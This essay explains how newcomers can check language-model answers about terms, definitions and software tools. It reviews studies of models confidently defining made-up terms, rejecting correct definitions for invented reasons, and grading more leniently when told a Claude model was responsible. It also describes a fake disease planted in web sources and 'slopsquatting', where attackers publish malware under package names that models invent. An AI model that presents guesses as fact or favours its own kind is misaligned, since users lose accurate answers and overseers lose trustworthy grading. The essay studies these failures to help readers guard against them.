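Few documents define all their terms, and a model will often fill the gaps from memory. In the flooring experiment, Claude added definitions to its glossary, some taken from the text and others written from its own knowledge. Claude labelled which were which only after Kwiatek and Kodura asked where the definitions came from, and it flagged its own as needing an expert's review. The researchers don't report checking whether the labels were right.

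ChatGPT and Gemini also added terms in the other language. The prompt specified empty columns for these, so that a human translator could fill them in later.

Ralli, Di Nunzio and colleagues argue in *Exploring the Human–AI Continuum in Terminology Management* that people can delegate term extraction to a model much more safely than the writing of definitions. You can check an extracted term against the text. A definition has to identify what kind of thing the concept is and how it differs from related concepts, and fluent wording can hide a mistake in either.

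Their example is "personal data" in European privacy law. You could shorten the legal definition to information that identifies a person or allows someone to identify them. This reads well but leaves out the law's explicit mention of indirect identification, including by an identification number. The charity's employee might conclude from this that a donor list stops being personal data once the names are removed, even if every row still has a donor number.

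Ralli and colleagues recommend telling the model not to add terms that aren't in the source, keeping the passages that support each entry, and marking definitions as AI-generated if a model wrote them. They haven't yet tested their criteria in practice, but the advice takes little effort to follow. The employee can ask the model to quote the sentence that supports each definition and to leave the definition blank if there isn't one. Searching the document for each quotation then takes a few seconds.

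### Relations between terms

A glossary can have the right terms and sound definitions and still misrepresent how the terms are related. Boudourides (2026) tried to measure this in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and the results look alarming. The main test used the 1911 edition of Roget's Thesaurus, which sorts English words under about a thousand headings. Boudourides picked 30 headings at random and asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to reproduce from memory the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and cross-references under each one.

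Boudourides then turned the book's entries and the model's answers into networks linking each heading to its words. Of the 1,066 items in the model's network, 1,005 (94.3 percent) were missing from the book's, and Boudourides counted them all as fabricated. He concludes that the model reproduced the form of a thesaurus but invented its content, partly because of how language models work.

The test doesn't support that conclusion. It measures how well a small model can recite Roget's 1911 thesaurus, and a person who knows English perfectly well would also fail. An ordinary modern synonym counts as fabricated if Roget didn't list it. Boudourides notes that many of the model's words were modern synonyms, and by a separate measure, its nouns and adjectives were moderately close in meaning to Roget's. The study didn't include a comparison with a modern thesaurus or a run in which the model was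 given the 1911 text, and both would have been useful.

The count also seems to contain a mistake. For its clearest evidence, the paper compares the ten most central words in Roget's network, which are about right-handedness ("dexter", "starboard"), with the ten most central in the model's, which are all shades of brown. Boudourides presents the colours as replacements for Roget's words and writes that none of them is in the original, but the thesaurus has a heading for brown. Wiktionary's *Roget MICRA thesaurus/Class III*, a lightly expanded electronic text of the 1911 edition, lists seven of the ten words under it, including "tawny", "russet" and "sepia", and an eighth appears in the phrase "brown as mahogany".

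Boudourides used a different copy, the *Roget's Thesaurus of English Words and Phrases* on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Its credits trace it to an earlier Gutenberg file, apparently the same text that Wiktionary reproduces, so it almost certainly included the colours. The program that read the file may have missed the entry, or the comparison may have covered only the 30 sampled headings, with the model giving the colours under one of those. Either way, the count of fabrications includes words that are in the book.

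Boudourides measured centrality with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. PageRank splits a heading's score among the words it points to, so each word in a short entry gets a larger share. Roget's entry on right-handedness is very short, so the ranking probably picked out short entries, which need not be important ideas. The similar overall shape of the two networks isn't informative either, because the prompt asked for lists under headings, and any answer in that format would have produced much the same shape.

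For a second test, on facts about 1,532 philosophers from the database Wikidata, Boudourides reports that 58.5 percent of the model's answers about citizenship were correct, but also that 97.4 percent of its answers were hallucinations. These figures can't both be right as described. The second is probably the share of wrong answers that were hallucinations.

So the study gives no usable estimate of how often models get relations wrong, and the better evidence is anecdotal. When Dudycz asked the model to design the checkout software, ideas from room reservation kept appearing in the part for cashiers. Heinisch found the relations between university terms generally usable, but only for someone who could remove the German ones.

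Relations between terms are easier to check if the newcomer asks the model to state each one in a fixed form, such as "another name for", "a kind of" or "a step in". In the employee's glossary, entity resolution would be another name for record linkage, and blocking would be a step in it. The employee should be able to check both statements within a few pages of an introductory chapter on record linkage.

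## Whether a model admits that it does not know a term

Newcomers also ask models about terms they have picked up from a talk, a job advertisement or a colleague, which they may have misheard or only half remember. If the term doesn't exist, the most useful reply is that the model doesn't recognise it, preferably with a guess at what the person meant. Models sometimes reply like this, but they often define the term as if it were real.

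### Why a definition looks like confirmation

Suppose the charity's employee once heard a talk explaining that matching software can give less weight to a shared surname when it is common. Two donors called Smith may well be different people, whereas two called Featherstonehaugh are probably the same person. Splink's documentation calls this a term frequency adjustment, but the employee remembers it as "surname discounting" and asks a model what that means in record linkage.

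A model can work out an answer from a term's words alone. It might reply that surname discounting gives less weight to matches on common surnames. This correctly describes a real technique and agrees with what the employee remembers from the talk. The employee now seems to have two sources for the term, but the model got it only from the question. A search for the term will probably find a lot about finance and nothing about record linkage.

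In April 2025, people noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, would explain almost any made-up phrase typed with the word "meaning". Slashdot's *Google AI Fabricates Explanations For Nonexistent Idioms* (2025), which summarises a *Wired* report, gives the example "a loose dog won't surf". The summaries treated such phrases as established sayings, explained their origins and sometimes added links. Ziang Xiao, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, blamed word-by-word prediction and the models' tendency to please people.

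Anyone can guess what a new idiom might mean, and a guess would have been harmless if Google had labelled it as a guess. Many technical terms are just as easy to interpret because they combine ordinary words, so a newcomer can't tell from a sensible definition whether anyone uses the term.

### Asking what a term means, or whether it exists

The wording of a question makes a large difference to whether a model admits that it does not know a term, as Jung and Gonen (2026) found in *PhantomBench*. They generated about 62,000 names for things that don't exist, including nearly 37,000 terms in medicine, science and law. To make a term, their program took a real one and replaced half of its words, sometimes with new words made from parts of existing ones. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule". They kept only names that never appeared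 in a text collection of more than two trillion tokens. Two people rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones.

Some of the questions asked whether a name existed, while others took that for granted and asked what it meant, when it originated or where. A language model judged whether each answer abstained, and every answer that didn't counted as a hallucination. Across six widely used small models, the hallucination rate was 16 percent for questions about existence and 33 percent for questions about meaning. The gap was wider for some larger models, which Jung and Gonen tested on about 1,000 of the invented terms:

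| Model | Treated the term as real when asked if it exists | Treated it as real when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% |

For invented terms, the existence question worked better in all 16 set-ups that had separate figures. It wasn't always better for invented events and titles, such as festivals and conferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro got those wrong about 29 percent of the time with either question. Models also did worse when asked about a term's advantages, the origin of its name or similar terms than when asked for a date or place, so "What are the advantages of surname discounting?" is probably a poor opening question.

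These rates show how much a reply is worth as evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that a half-remembered term is real. If a model gives the reply in question for a share *r* of real terms and a share *f* of invented ones, then after that reply

*P*(the term is real) = *r* / (*r* + *f*)

Gemini 2.5 Pro defined 35 percent of the invented terms. If it would define 95 percent of real ones, a definition raises the chance that a term is real from 50 to only 73 percent. When asked directly, it accepted 3 percent of the invented terms. If it would accept 90 percent of real ones, a "yes" raises the chance from 50 to 97 percent. The 95 and 90 percent figures are guesses, but even if the model accepted only 60 percent of real terms, a "yes" would still raise the chance to about 95 percent.

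A misremembered term usually resembles a real one, whereas the invented terms in this test include oddities such as "vibrator third palatalization". Because of that resemblance, a model may be more likely to accept the term as real, or it may recognise what the person meant and correct the mistake. Jung and Gonen's figures don't show which is more common. The models they tested are also dated by now, and only the two Gemini models were commercial.

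### Invented bacteria

Münch's team varied how realistic the names were. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues tested 57 models on 200 invented names for bacteria. A real species has a two-part Latin name, such as *Escherichia coli*, in which the first word is the genus. The researchers made four sets of 50 names:

- two English words, such as "Blue Apple"
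- two random Latin words, such as "Corpus magnum"
- a real genus with an invented second word, such as "Escherichia phantasmus"
- an invented genus with a real second word, such as "Pseudobacterium coli"

The models had to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also allowed the answer "NA", for no information. The best models rated their knowledge as intermediate or extensive in no more than 0.5 percent of their answers, and the weakest did so in about 65 percent. If "limited" also counts as a mistake, the error rates range from about 0.5 to 92 percent.

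That second range is a somewhat unfair measure, because refusing was the only honest response in the version without "NA". The test also recorded the level of knowledge each model reported, and a model that reports "limited" knowledge might still decline to describe the species. Bacteria are probably an easy case too, since biologists keep public registries of species names and record linkage has no such registry for its terms.

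### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev created BullshitBench to test whether models challenge questions that make no sense. Version 2, which he describes in *BullshitBench v2* under the name petergpt, has 100 questions, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The questions use 13 techniques, such as asking about a plausible framework that doesn't exist, applying a real mechanism where it doesn't belong, and nesting one piece of nonsense inside another.

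Most of the benchmark's questions combine real terms in a senseless way. An equivalent for the charity might be "How should we set the half-life of a postcode when we match donors by surname?" A model could know every word and still fail to object. If Gostev spread the questions evenly over the techniques, only about eight of the 100 would involve an invented framework, so the benchmark only partly measures whether a model admits that it doesn't know a term.

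According to Arena, a company that publishes rankings of AI models, three models judge every answer: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer shows clear pushback if it rejects the question, and partial recognition if it points out a problem but goes along with the question anyway. Any other answer counts as accepting the nonsense. The score is the average of the three judgements, and the judges agree about 80 percent of the time.

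Arena reports results for 88 configurations, which are models at particular reasoning settings. The rate of clear pushback ranged from 2 to 91 percent:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Arena writes that Claude models took the top eleven places, with scores of 74 percent or higher. That can't be quite right if Qwen scored 78 percent, but Claude models clearly did best overall. Smaller differences are less reliable, because with 100 questions a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Gemini may therefore not have got worse between versions 3 and 3.1.

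By May 2026, Gostev's leaderboard had grown to 156 configurations. The chat version of GPT-5.5, added that month, clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27. On the 55 general questions in the first version of BullshitBench, it clearly pushed back on eight and accepted 27. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are more useful for seeing how widely models vary than for choosing one now.

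Longer reasoning before answering often lowered a model's score. In most model families outside Anthropic's, the best version with reasoning pushed back less than the best version without it. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they are given, so they use the extra reasoning to answer instead of questioning the premise.

Jung and Gonen also found that reasoning models invented more, except when asked directly whether something existed. But GPT-OSS 20B invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one, so the amount of reasoning may matter less than how developers trained the model to reason.

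The scoring may also explain part of the effect. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the answers, argues that the benchmark rewards flat refusals to engage as well as spotting nonsense. An answer that identifies the problem and then tries to help gets only partial credit, though it may be the best kind for a newcomer if it supplies the right term. Counting the answers that got partial credit would raise GPT-5.5's result from 34 to 73 percent.

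Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both a judge and the top scorer, but one biased judge out of three is unlikely to explain its 43-point lead over GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a related test, in which Mythos 5.1 graded examples of bad behaviour. It was more lenient when told that a Claude model was responsible, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10.

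### A made-up disease with papers behind it

A model may also recognise an invented term because someone has put it on the web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to show students where language models get their information. In a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes mentioning the name in a few blogs and then posting fake papers as preprints, which are papers posted without peer review.

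The papers contained plenty of warnings. The lead author's university and city did not exist, the methods section said that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Even so, chatbots began to suggest bixonimania to people who described sore eyes and long hours at a screen, after ruling out more common conditions such as allergies. A paper in a peer-reviewed journal then cited it as an emerging condition, which made it look even more credible.

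Osmanovic Thunström blames training data gathered from the web, though some chatbots may have found the posts through live search. Either way, the experiment tested how models handle planted sources, which is a different problem from how they handle unknown terms. A model that reliably declined to answer about names it had never seen could still have repeated this one. A newcomer who searched for the name would also have found it, and would have had to open a preprint to see that it was a joke.

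### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic used to address obscure topics in its system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The prompts it published in 2024 told Claude to warn of possible hallucination when a question concerned something unlikely to appear more than once or twice on the internet. When Claude cited papers or books without access to search, it was also supposed to tell people to check the citations.

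These instructions targeted rare facts, where the statistical arguments about hallucination predict errors. But a general warning doesn't show which part of an answer is wrong, and the model has to identify the topic as obscure before it can give one. It may fail to do so when an invented term is built from common words.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, is less specific. It asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance where relevant, and to avoid sounding more or less confident than it is. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also says that admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. Its first version, from 2024, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

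Under that ranking, a model that doesn't know "surname discounting" should offer a cautious guess if the guess is likely enough to be right, and otherwise decline. In this case, a guess from the words alone would describe the technique correctly. If the model labelled it as a guess, the employee would also know to check whether anyone uses the term.

Models don't always follow these documents. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The later Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.57. This was slightly below Mythos 5's score, but the difference was within the margin of error.

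The company Artificial Analysis made that test and has since replaced it with a harder version. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, when it should have abstained, out of all those it didn't get right.

Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, answered the most questions correctly (68 percent) and had a net score of 46 on a scale from −100 to 100. So it must have answered about 22 percent wrongly and left about 10 percent unanswered or only partly answered. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69 percent (22/32).

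Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those two figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered. It answered fewer questions than Fable 5.1 but made far fewer mistakes.

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each error. With the 3-point penalty that Kalai and colleagues used in their experiment, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Newcomers have more reason than most to use the heavier penalty, because they have trouble spotting wrong answers. But the questions are about real facts, so the scores don't directly show how either model would respond to an invented term.

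### The cost of abstaining too often

A model can avoid inventing anything by never answering. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis's test, 4 percent, but its net score wasn't among the top three, so it can't have been above 46. That means the model got at most about 48 percent of the questions right and left roughly half or more unanswered or partly answered.

Jung and Gonen saw the same trade-off. The three small models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Models generally treated rare real terms much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the abstention rate for invented names had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare names and 0.32 with the rate for common names.

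This is awkward for newcomers, because specialists use many rare terms. A new term may also be missing from the training data. Fable 5.1's training cutoff is June 2026, so a term coined that autumn would be as unfamiliar to it as an invented one. If a model replies that it doesn't recognise a term, that is a reason to check the spelling and search for the term, but it doesn't show that the term is wrong.

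A reply that declines to answer can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to answer and found that 23 made factual claims about related things. Eleven of those were false or referred to something that doesn't exist. If a model says it doesn't know "surname discounting" but suggests another term, the employee needs to check that term too.

Models can also be too cautious when judging definitions. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing important words with related ones. They asked five models whether each definition was correct.

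Most models spotted the faults but also rejected many correct definitions, sometimes for reasons they had made up. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which often noticed a problem but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers had expected the models to accept the correct definitions and miss many of the faults. As in the other studies, explicit reasoning didn't reliably help.

The test may exaggerate the problem. The published prompt has a space for the definition but none for the term, so unless the definition included the term, the models had to judge it without knowing what it defined. Some rejections may also have been reasonable objections to terse wording. Still, a model's verdict seems to depend partly on how the question is asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was tested in both studies, accepted a third of the invented terms when Jung and Gonen asked what they meant. When Ejaz and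 colleagues asked whether definitions of real terms were correct, it was among the models that did better at spotting faulty definitions than at accepting correct ones.

### Wordings that help

The best-supported advice is to ask whether a term exists before asking what it means. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this cut the error rate on invented terms from 35 percent to 3 percent. Telling a model that wrong answers will be penalized also makes it decline to answer more often, though in Kalai and colleagues' experiment the increase was too small. Turning up the reasoning setting does not reliably help.

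The employee could therefore start by asking, "Is 'surname discounting' an established term in record linkage? I may have misremembered it." The second sentence seems sensible because it gives the model an easy way to answer no, though Jung and Gonen didn't test it.

The employee can then open a new conversation and ask, without using the doubtful term, "In record linkage, what do people call giving less weight to a match when the surname is common?" The model can't repeat the term from the question, because the question doesn't contain it. If it replies with "term frequency adjustment", the employee can look that up in Splink's documentation. If it replies with "surname discounting", that is some evidence that the doubtful term is in use.

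## Listing existing tools and software packages

Once the employee knows that the problem is called record linkage, they can ask a model which software already handles it. A good answer could save them weeks of writing their own. But the answer may omit suitable tools or consist mostly of the few that the model usually lists, and some of the packages or features in it may not exist.

### Asking for the list

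Programmers often simply ask for options. Willison (2025), in *Here’s how I use LLMs to help me write code*, gives the example "what are options for HTTP libraries in Rust? Include usage examples". (Rust is a programming language, and an HTTP library is code for fetching web pages.) This works for an experienced developer who already knows what kind of tool to ask for and can judge the examples. A newcomer has to tell the model more, and it helps to ask in stages. The employee might begin:

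"I need to match two lists of about 100,000 donors each. Many names are misspelled and many addresses are old. I know some Python, we have no budget, and the data can't leave our computers. What kinds of tools do people use for record linkage? Don't name products yet."

The constraints are included because the model can't infer them. For example, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) points out that some organisations only accept packages from publishers they trust. The employee's rule about donor data excludes online matching services, however good they are.

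Describing the situation seems to matter more than finding the best wording. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, open questions such as "how do i deploy this?" inside four small starter projects and collected 2,430 responses. Across five wordings of the same request, the agent's choice of tool was 76 percent stable on average. Changing the project made more difference. To put an application online, the agent always chose the service Vercel for the two JavaScript web projects but usually chose Railway for the Python project.

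Claude Code could read the project's files, whereas a chatbot may have only what the employee types. Claude Code sometimes asked for missing information, such as how many background jobs to expect, but Ong and Vikati counted only 136 responses in which it asked a question instead of choosing a tool. It is therefore better to give such details up front.

The answer to the first prompt would probably include free packages for Python or R, desktop programs for cleaning data, the duplicate finders built into many donor databases, and paid services. Without this step, a list may mix tools that compete with tools that people use together. The same problem appears in Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up to Ong and Vikati's study that tests the newer model Claude Fable 5. A third of the model's answers about databases named Neon, a company that hosts databases, but always as a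 place to run PostgreSQL, the database program the model had picked. Someone new to databases could mistake Neon and PostgreSQL for alternatives.

The employee can then ask about one kind at a time:

"Name up to four free Python packages for this, including a newer one. For each, say who maintains it, what it is bad at and when you would choose something else. If you aren't sure that a package exists, say so."

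The question about weaknesses is needed because a list of strengths makes every option sound suitable. For example, Splink isn't designed for matching on a single column of free text, according to its documentation. If the charity had kept only names, this limitation would rule Splink out, but a description of its speed and accuracy wouldn't reveal it.

None of these studies tested whether asking about weaknesses improves a list, but models can often name the limits of a choice. When Fable 5 wrote its own cache (a temporary store of recent results) instead of using an existing product, it named Redis as the replacement in all 16 cases. In one case, it explained that its cache suited a program running as a single process.

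### The pull towards familiar tools

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks that didn't specify a library. The models used pandas, a 2010 library for working with tables, in 58 percent of the tasks. They never used Polars, a rival from 2020 that was gaining followers on GitHub about twice as fast. When asked for the initial code for a web server, the models used Flask, also from 2010, in 88 percent of responses and the newer FastAPI in 9 percent.

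Some of the study's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across the 525 tasks, which Twist and colleagues call surprisingly few. But the benchmark's own solutions used only 34. The models also used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did without it. That may be wasteful, but a solution can differ from the reference and still be good, and the prompt had told the models to use an external library. (Twist and colleagues tried other wordings and saw similar preferences.)

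The direct comparisons between competing packages are more convincing, but the models tested are now well out of date. Even then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the better models, used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

A preference for well-known tools also has advantages. Willison chooses libraries that are stable and popular enough for a model's training data to include many examples of them. Newcomers benefit too, because popular tools usually have more tutorials and more people who can answer questions. The preference does harm when the popular tool doesn't fit the job and the newcomer can't tell.

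More recent models still have strong favourites, but some of these are newer tools. In Ong and Vikati's study of three Claude models, GitHub Actions made up 94 percent of the picks for automated testing and release, and Stripe made up 91 percent for payments. But Redux, long a standard way to keep track of data in a web application, was never the first choice. The models also picked the established Jest far less often than the newer Vitest for testing JavaScript. In the follow-up, Fable 5 chose the newer database library Drizzle over Prisma by 13 picks to one.

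These figures cover only Claude models working in new, nearly empty projects, and Claude also extracted the picks from the responses. Amplifying, the company behind both studies, sells private versions of the benchmark to toolmakers, so it has an interest in showing that models' choices matter. As Ong and Vikati acknowledge, the counts can't show whether models pick a tool because it is better or because it appears more often in the training data.

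Newer Claude models also write their own code more often instead of using an existing tool. Custom code made up 21 percent of Fable 5's picks, compared with 11 percent of Sonnet 4.5's. One response included a custom login system, with the explanation that the online service Supabase needed an account only the user could open. That reason wouldn't apply to a list the employee had asked for, because they could open an account in a few minutes.

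So an employee who tells a coding agent to "match these two lists" may get new matching code and never hear of Splink. Asking first for a list of existing tools avoids this. A model's recommendations are a poor guide to the tools it uses, so asking may well turn up different ones. Twist and colleagues asked their eight models to rank libraries for five kinds of project, then compared each ranking with the libraries the model actually used. The two agreed to a statistically significant degree in only nine of the 40 cases, but most projects involved only a few libraries, so the comparison could easily have missed real agreement.

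Agents working on established projects use a much wider range of packages. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to public projects, and found that the agents' code used 3,988 different external packages. They suggest that agents choose more widely when they know the project's context and have more freedom. But only 1.3 percent of the changes added a new package to a project, so much of this variety probably comes from packages that people had already chosen.

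### Options that never appear

A model may mention a tool without recommending it. Fable 5 never made SendGrid, a well-known service for sending email from applications, its first choice, but mentioned it in 55 percent of its answers about email. A newcomer who asks only for the best tool may miss such options, so it helps to ask for alternatives too, and for the reasons they ranked lower.

That won't help with a tool the model never mentions. Redux appeared in none of Fable 5's answers about keeping track of data in web applications, even as an alternative. Amplifying still labels it "known, not chosen", though these answers can't show that Fable 5 knows it. It probably does, since the earlier Claude models had mentioned Redux 23 times.

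Repeating the question can bring up other tools. In the February study, Amplifying ran each prompt three times with the same model and project, and all three runs gave the same tool in 73 percent of cases. The figure was 40 percent for live updates between a server and its users, where no tool dominates, so a single answer in a field like that is a poor guide to the options.

Unless a model searches, it can't list tools released after its training cutoff, however often it is asked. Willison usually doesn't mind, because older libraries have had more of their bugs fixed, and he researches newer ones without a model. Newcomers can compare the model's list with one that people maintain, such as Awesome Python, a collection of Python libraries. They can then ask specifically about any tool the model left out.

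### A feature that ChatGPT invented

A language model can list a real product with a feature it doesn't have. Soundslice, a website for practising music, has a scanner that turns photographs of sheet music into notation the site can play back. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty found screenshots of ChatGPT conversations in the error logs. They contained ASCII tablature, which is guitar music written with ordinary keyboard characters. The scanner couldn't read it, and the company had never advertised that it could, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*.

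The uploaded screenshots puzzled Holovaty for weeks. He found the explanation by trying ChatGPT, which was telling people to create a Soundslice account and import their tablature there to hear it played (Holovaty, 2025, *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*). PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development* reports that about five to ten of these screenshots arrived each day for a month or two. Others may have followed the advice without uploading a screenshot, or read it and never visited the site.

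The developers considered ignoring the uploads or adding a notice to the site saying that the feature didn't exist, but they decided to build the feature. Holovaty was glad to add a useful tool but uneasy about developing features in response to misinformation.

Few companies will do the same, so a newcomer should check any feature that a choice depends on. A model might tell the employee that a matching program can read the charity's donor database directly, when it only accepts spreadsheets. The program's website would confirm that the program exists, but the employee would have to check its documentation for the feature. Companies do sometimes add features, so an answer that was wrong last year may be right today, as happened with ChatGPT's claim about Soundslice.

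### Invented packages in 2023 and 2024

Researchers have studied invented packages more than other invented tools, partly because they are easy to count by checking names against a registry. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early study, and won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. It tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 on programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions. A model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages, so each was a request for code to do the kind of job a particular package does.

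The models produced 576,000 code samples. The researchers collected the package names from any installation commands in the code, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task required. They compared the names with lists of all packages on PyPI and npm, the registries for Python and JavaScript. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7 percent referred to packages that didn't exist. The rate was 5.2 percent for the commercial models and 21.7 percent for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 percent.

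Many of these errors recurred when the same prompt was run again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases, the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39 percent it never came back. So a newcomer who asks the same question again and gets the same package has learned little about whether it exists.

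Asking directly whether a package exists worked better. When asked "Is [package name] a valid Python package?", three of the four models tested answered correctly more than 75 percent of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, tended to label every name valid. This fits Jung and Gonen's later finding that models are more likely to answer that they don't know when the question is whether something exists.

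Models that named a wider range of packages also tended to invent more of them. This comparison between models doesn't prove that asking for twenty packages produces more invented ones than asking for four, but it does suggest keeping the list short. About 9 percent of the package names that the models invented for Python belonged to real JavaScript packages on npm.

### Invented packages in 2026

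Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026. Across 199,840 responses, invented names made up 3.63 to 5.02 percent of package mentions, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. These figures come from the paper's fourth version, from November, which replaces all the results in the earlier ones. People still quote the old figures of 4.62 to 6.10 percent and 127 names.

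| Model | Invented, all package mentions | Python | JavaScript | Responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The differences in the first column between the bottom three models are not statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate there but the lowest in the last column, mainly because it declined or gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the prompts. When it did answer, about 3.1 percent of its responses contained an invented package.

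DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, so the large gap between open and commercial models in 2024 has closed, at least for this model. Churilov also concludes that the five models perform about as well as the commercial models of 2024. That comparison is only approximate, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from installation commands and from import statements, which load packages in code. Spracklen and colleagues avoided import statements and asked the models to name the packages, which is closer to what a newcomer does.

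Every model invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript, whereas in 2024 the rate had been lower for Python. Churilov suggests that Python packages are named less consistently, which gives a model more ways to build a plausible wrong name. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing.

All five models invented packages more often on the prompts based on package descriptions than on the Stack Overflow questions. Across the models, about 5 percent of package mentions were invented on the description prompts and less than 3 percent on the Stack Overflow questions. The description prompts are probably the better guide for a newcomer, who also has a task but no package in mind. But those prompts were based on popular packages, so a less common task such as record linkage might produce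 more inventions, though the study didn't test this.

The test has other limits. The models couldn't look anything up, so it didn't measure answers with search. The prompts had been public since January 2025 and may have been in some models' training data, which would make the rates too low. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its results may not reflect its full ability. Two of the five models are small and cheap, and all five are now less capable than the leading models.

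### Why the count fell

The corrections show how hard it is to tell that a package doesn't exist. Churilov's earlier versions compared names with package lists from 2025, so they counted a real package as invented if someone had published it between the date of the list and the test in April 2026.

For version 4, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries on 7 and 8 November, using two methods for each registry. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. If a package existed, Churilov compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer, and still counted the package as invented if it was published after the answer.

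Import names caused more trouble. To use scikit-learn, a popular machine learning package, a programmer installs `scikit-learn` but writes `import sklearn`. A program that treats every import name as a package name will report some correct code as a hallucination. Version 4 removed these cases with a table of about 1,157 common import names. Rarer names can still be counted as hallucinations, so some of the remaining Python "inventions" are probably correct code.

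Claude Haiku 4.5's count of invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 dropped, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were packages that already existed and 44 were names that no registry would accept. Most of the rest were unclear. Rates for all five models fell by about a fifth.

The list of names that all five models invented also contained errors. The earlier versions reported 127 names, but the old method gave 139 when applied to the stored data. Of those 139, 26 were correct import statements and five belonged to packages that already existed. Removing these and four doubtful cases left 104.

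Those 104 names are less than 5 percent of the 2,282 different names the models invented, but they account for 42 percent of the invented mentions. More than half of them differ from a real package's name by a single character. Churilov suggests that the models learned some of them from the same tutorials and forum posts, which refer to packages by informal names. A second model's agreement is therefore weak evidence that a package exists.

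### Slopsquatting

If a package doesn't exist, the installation command normally fails and the newcomer loses a few minutes. But an attacker can find out which names models tend to invent and publish a harmful package under one of them. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. A person who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code, which can run on their computer and read files such as the charity's donor list.

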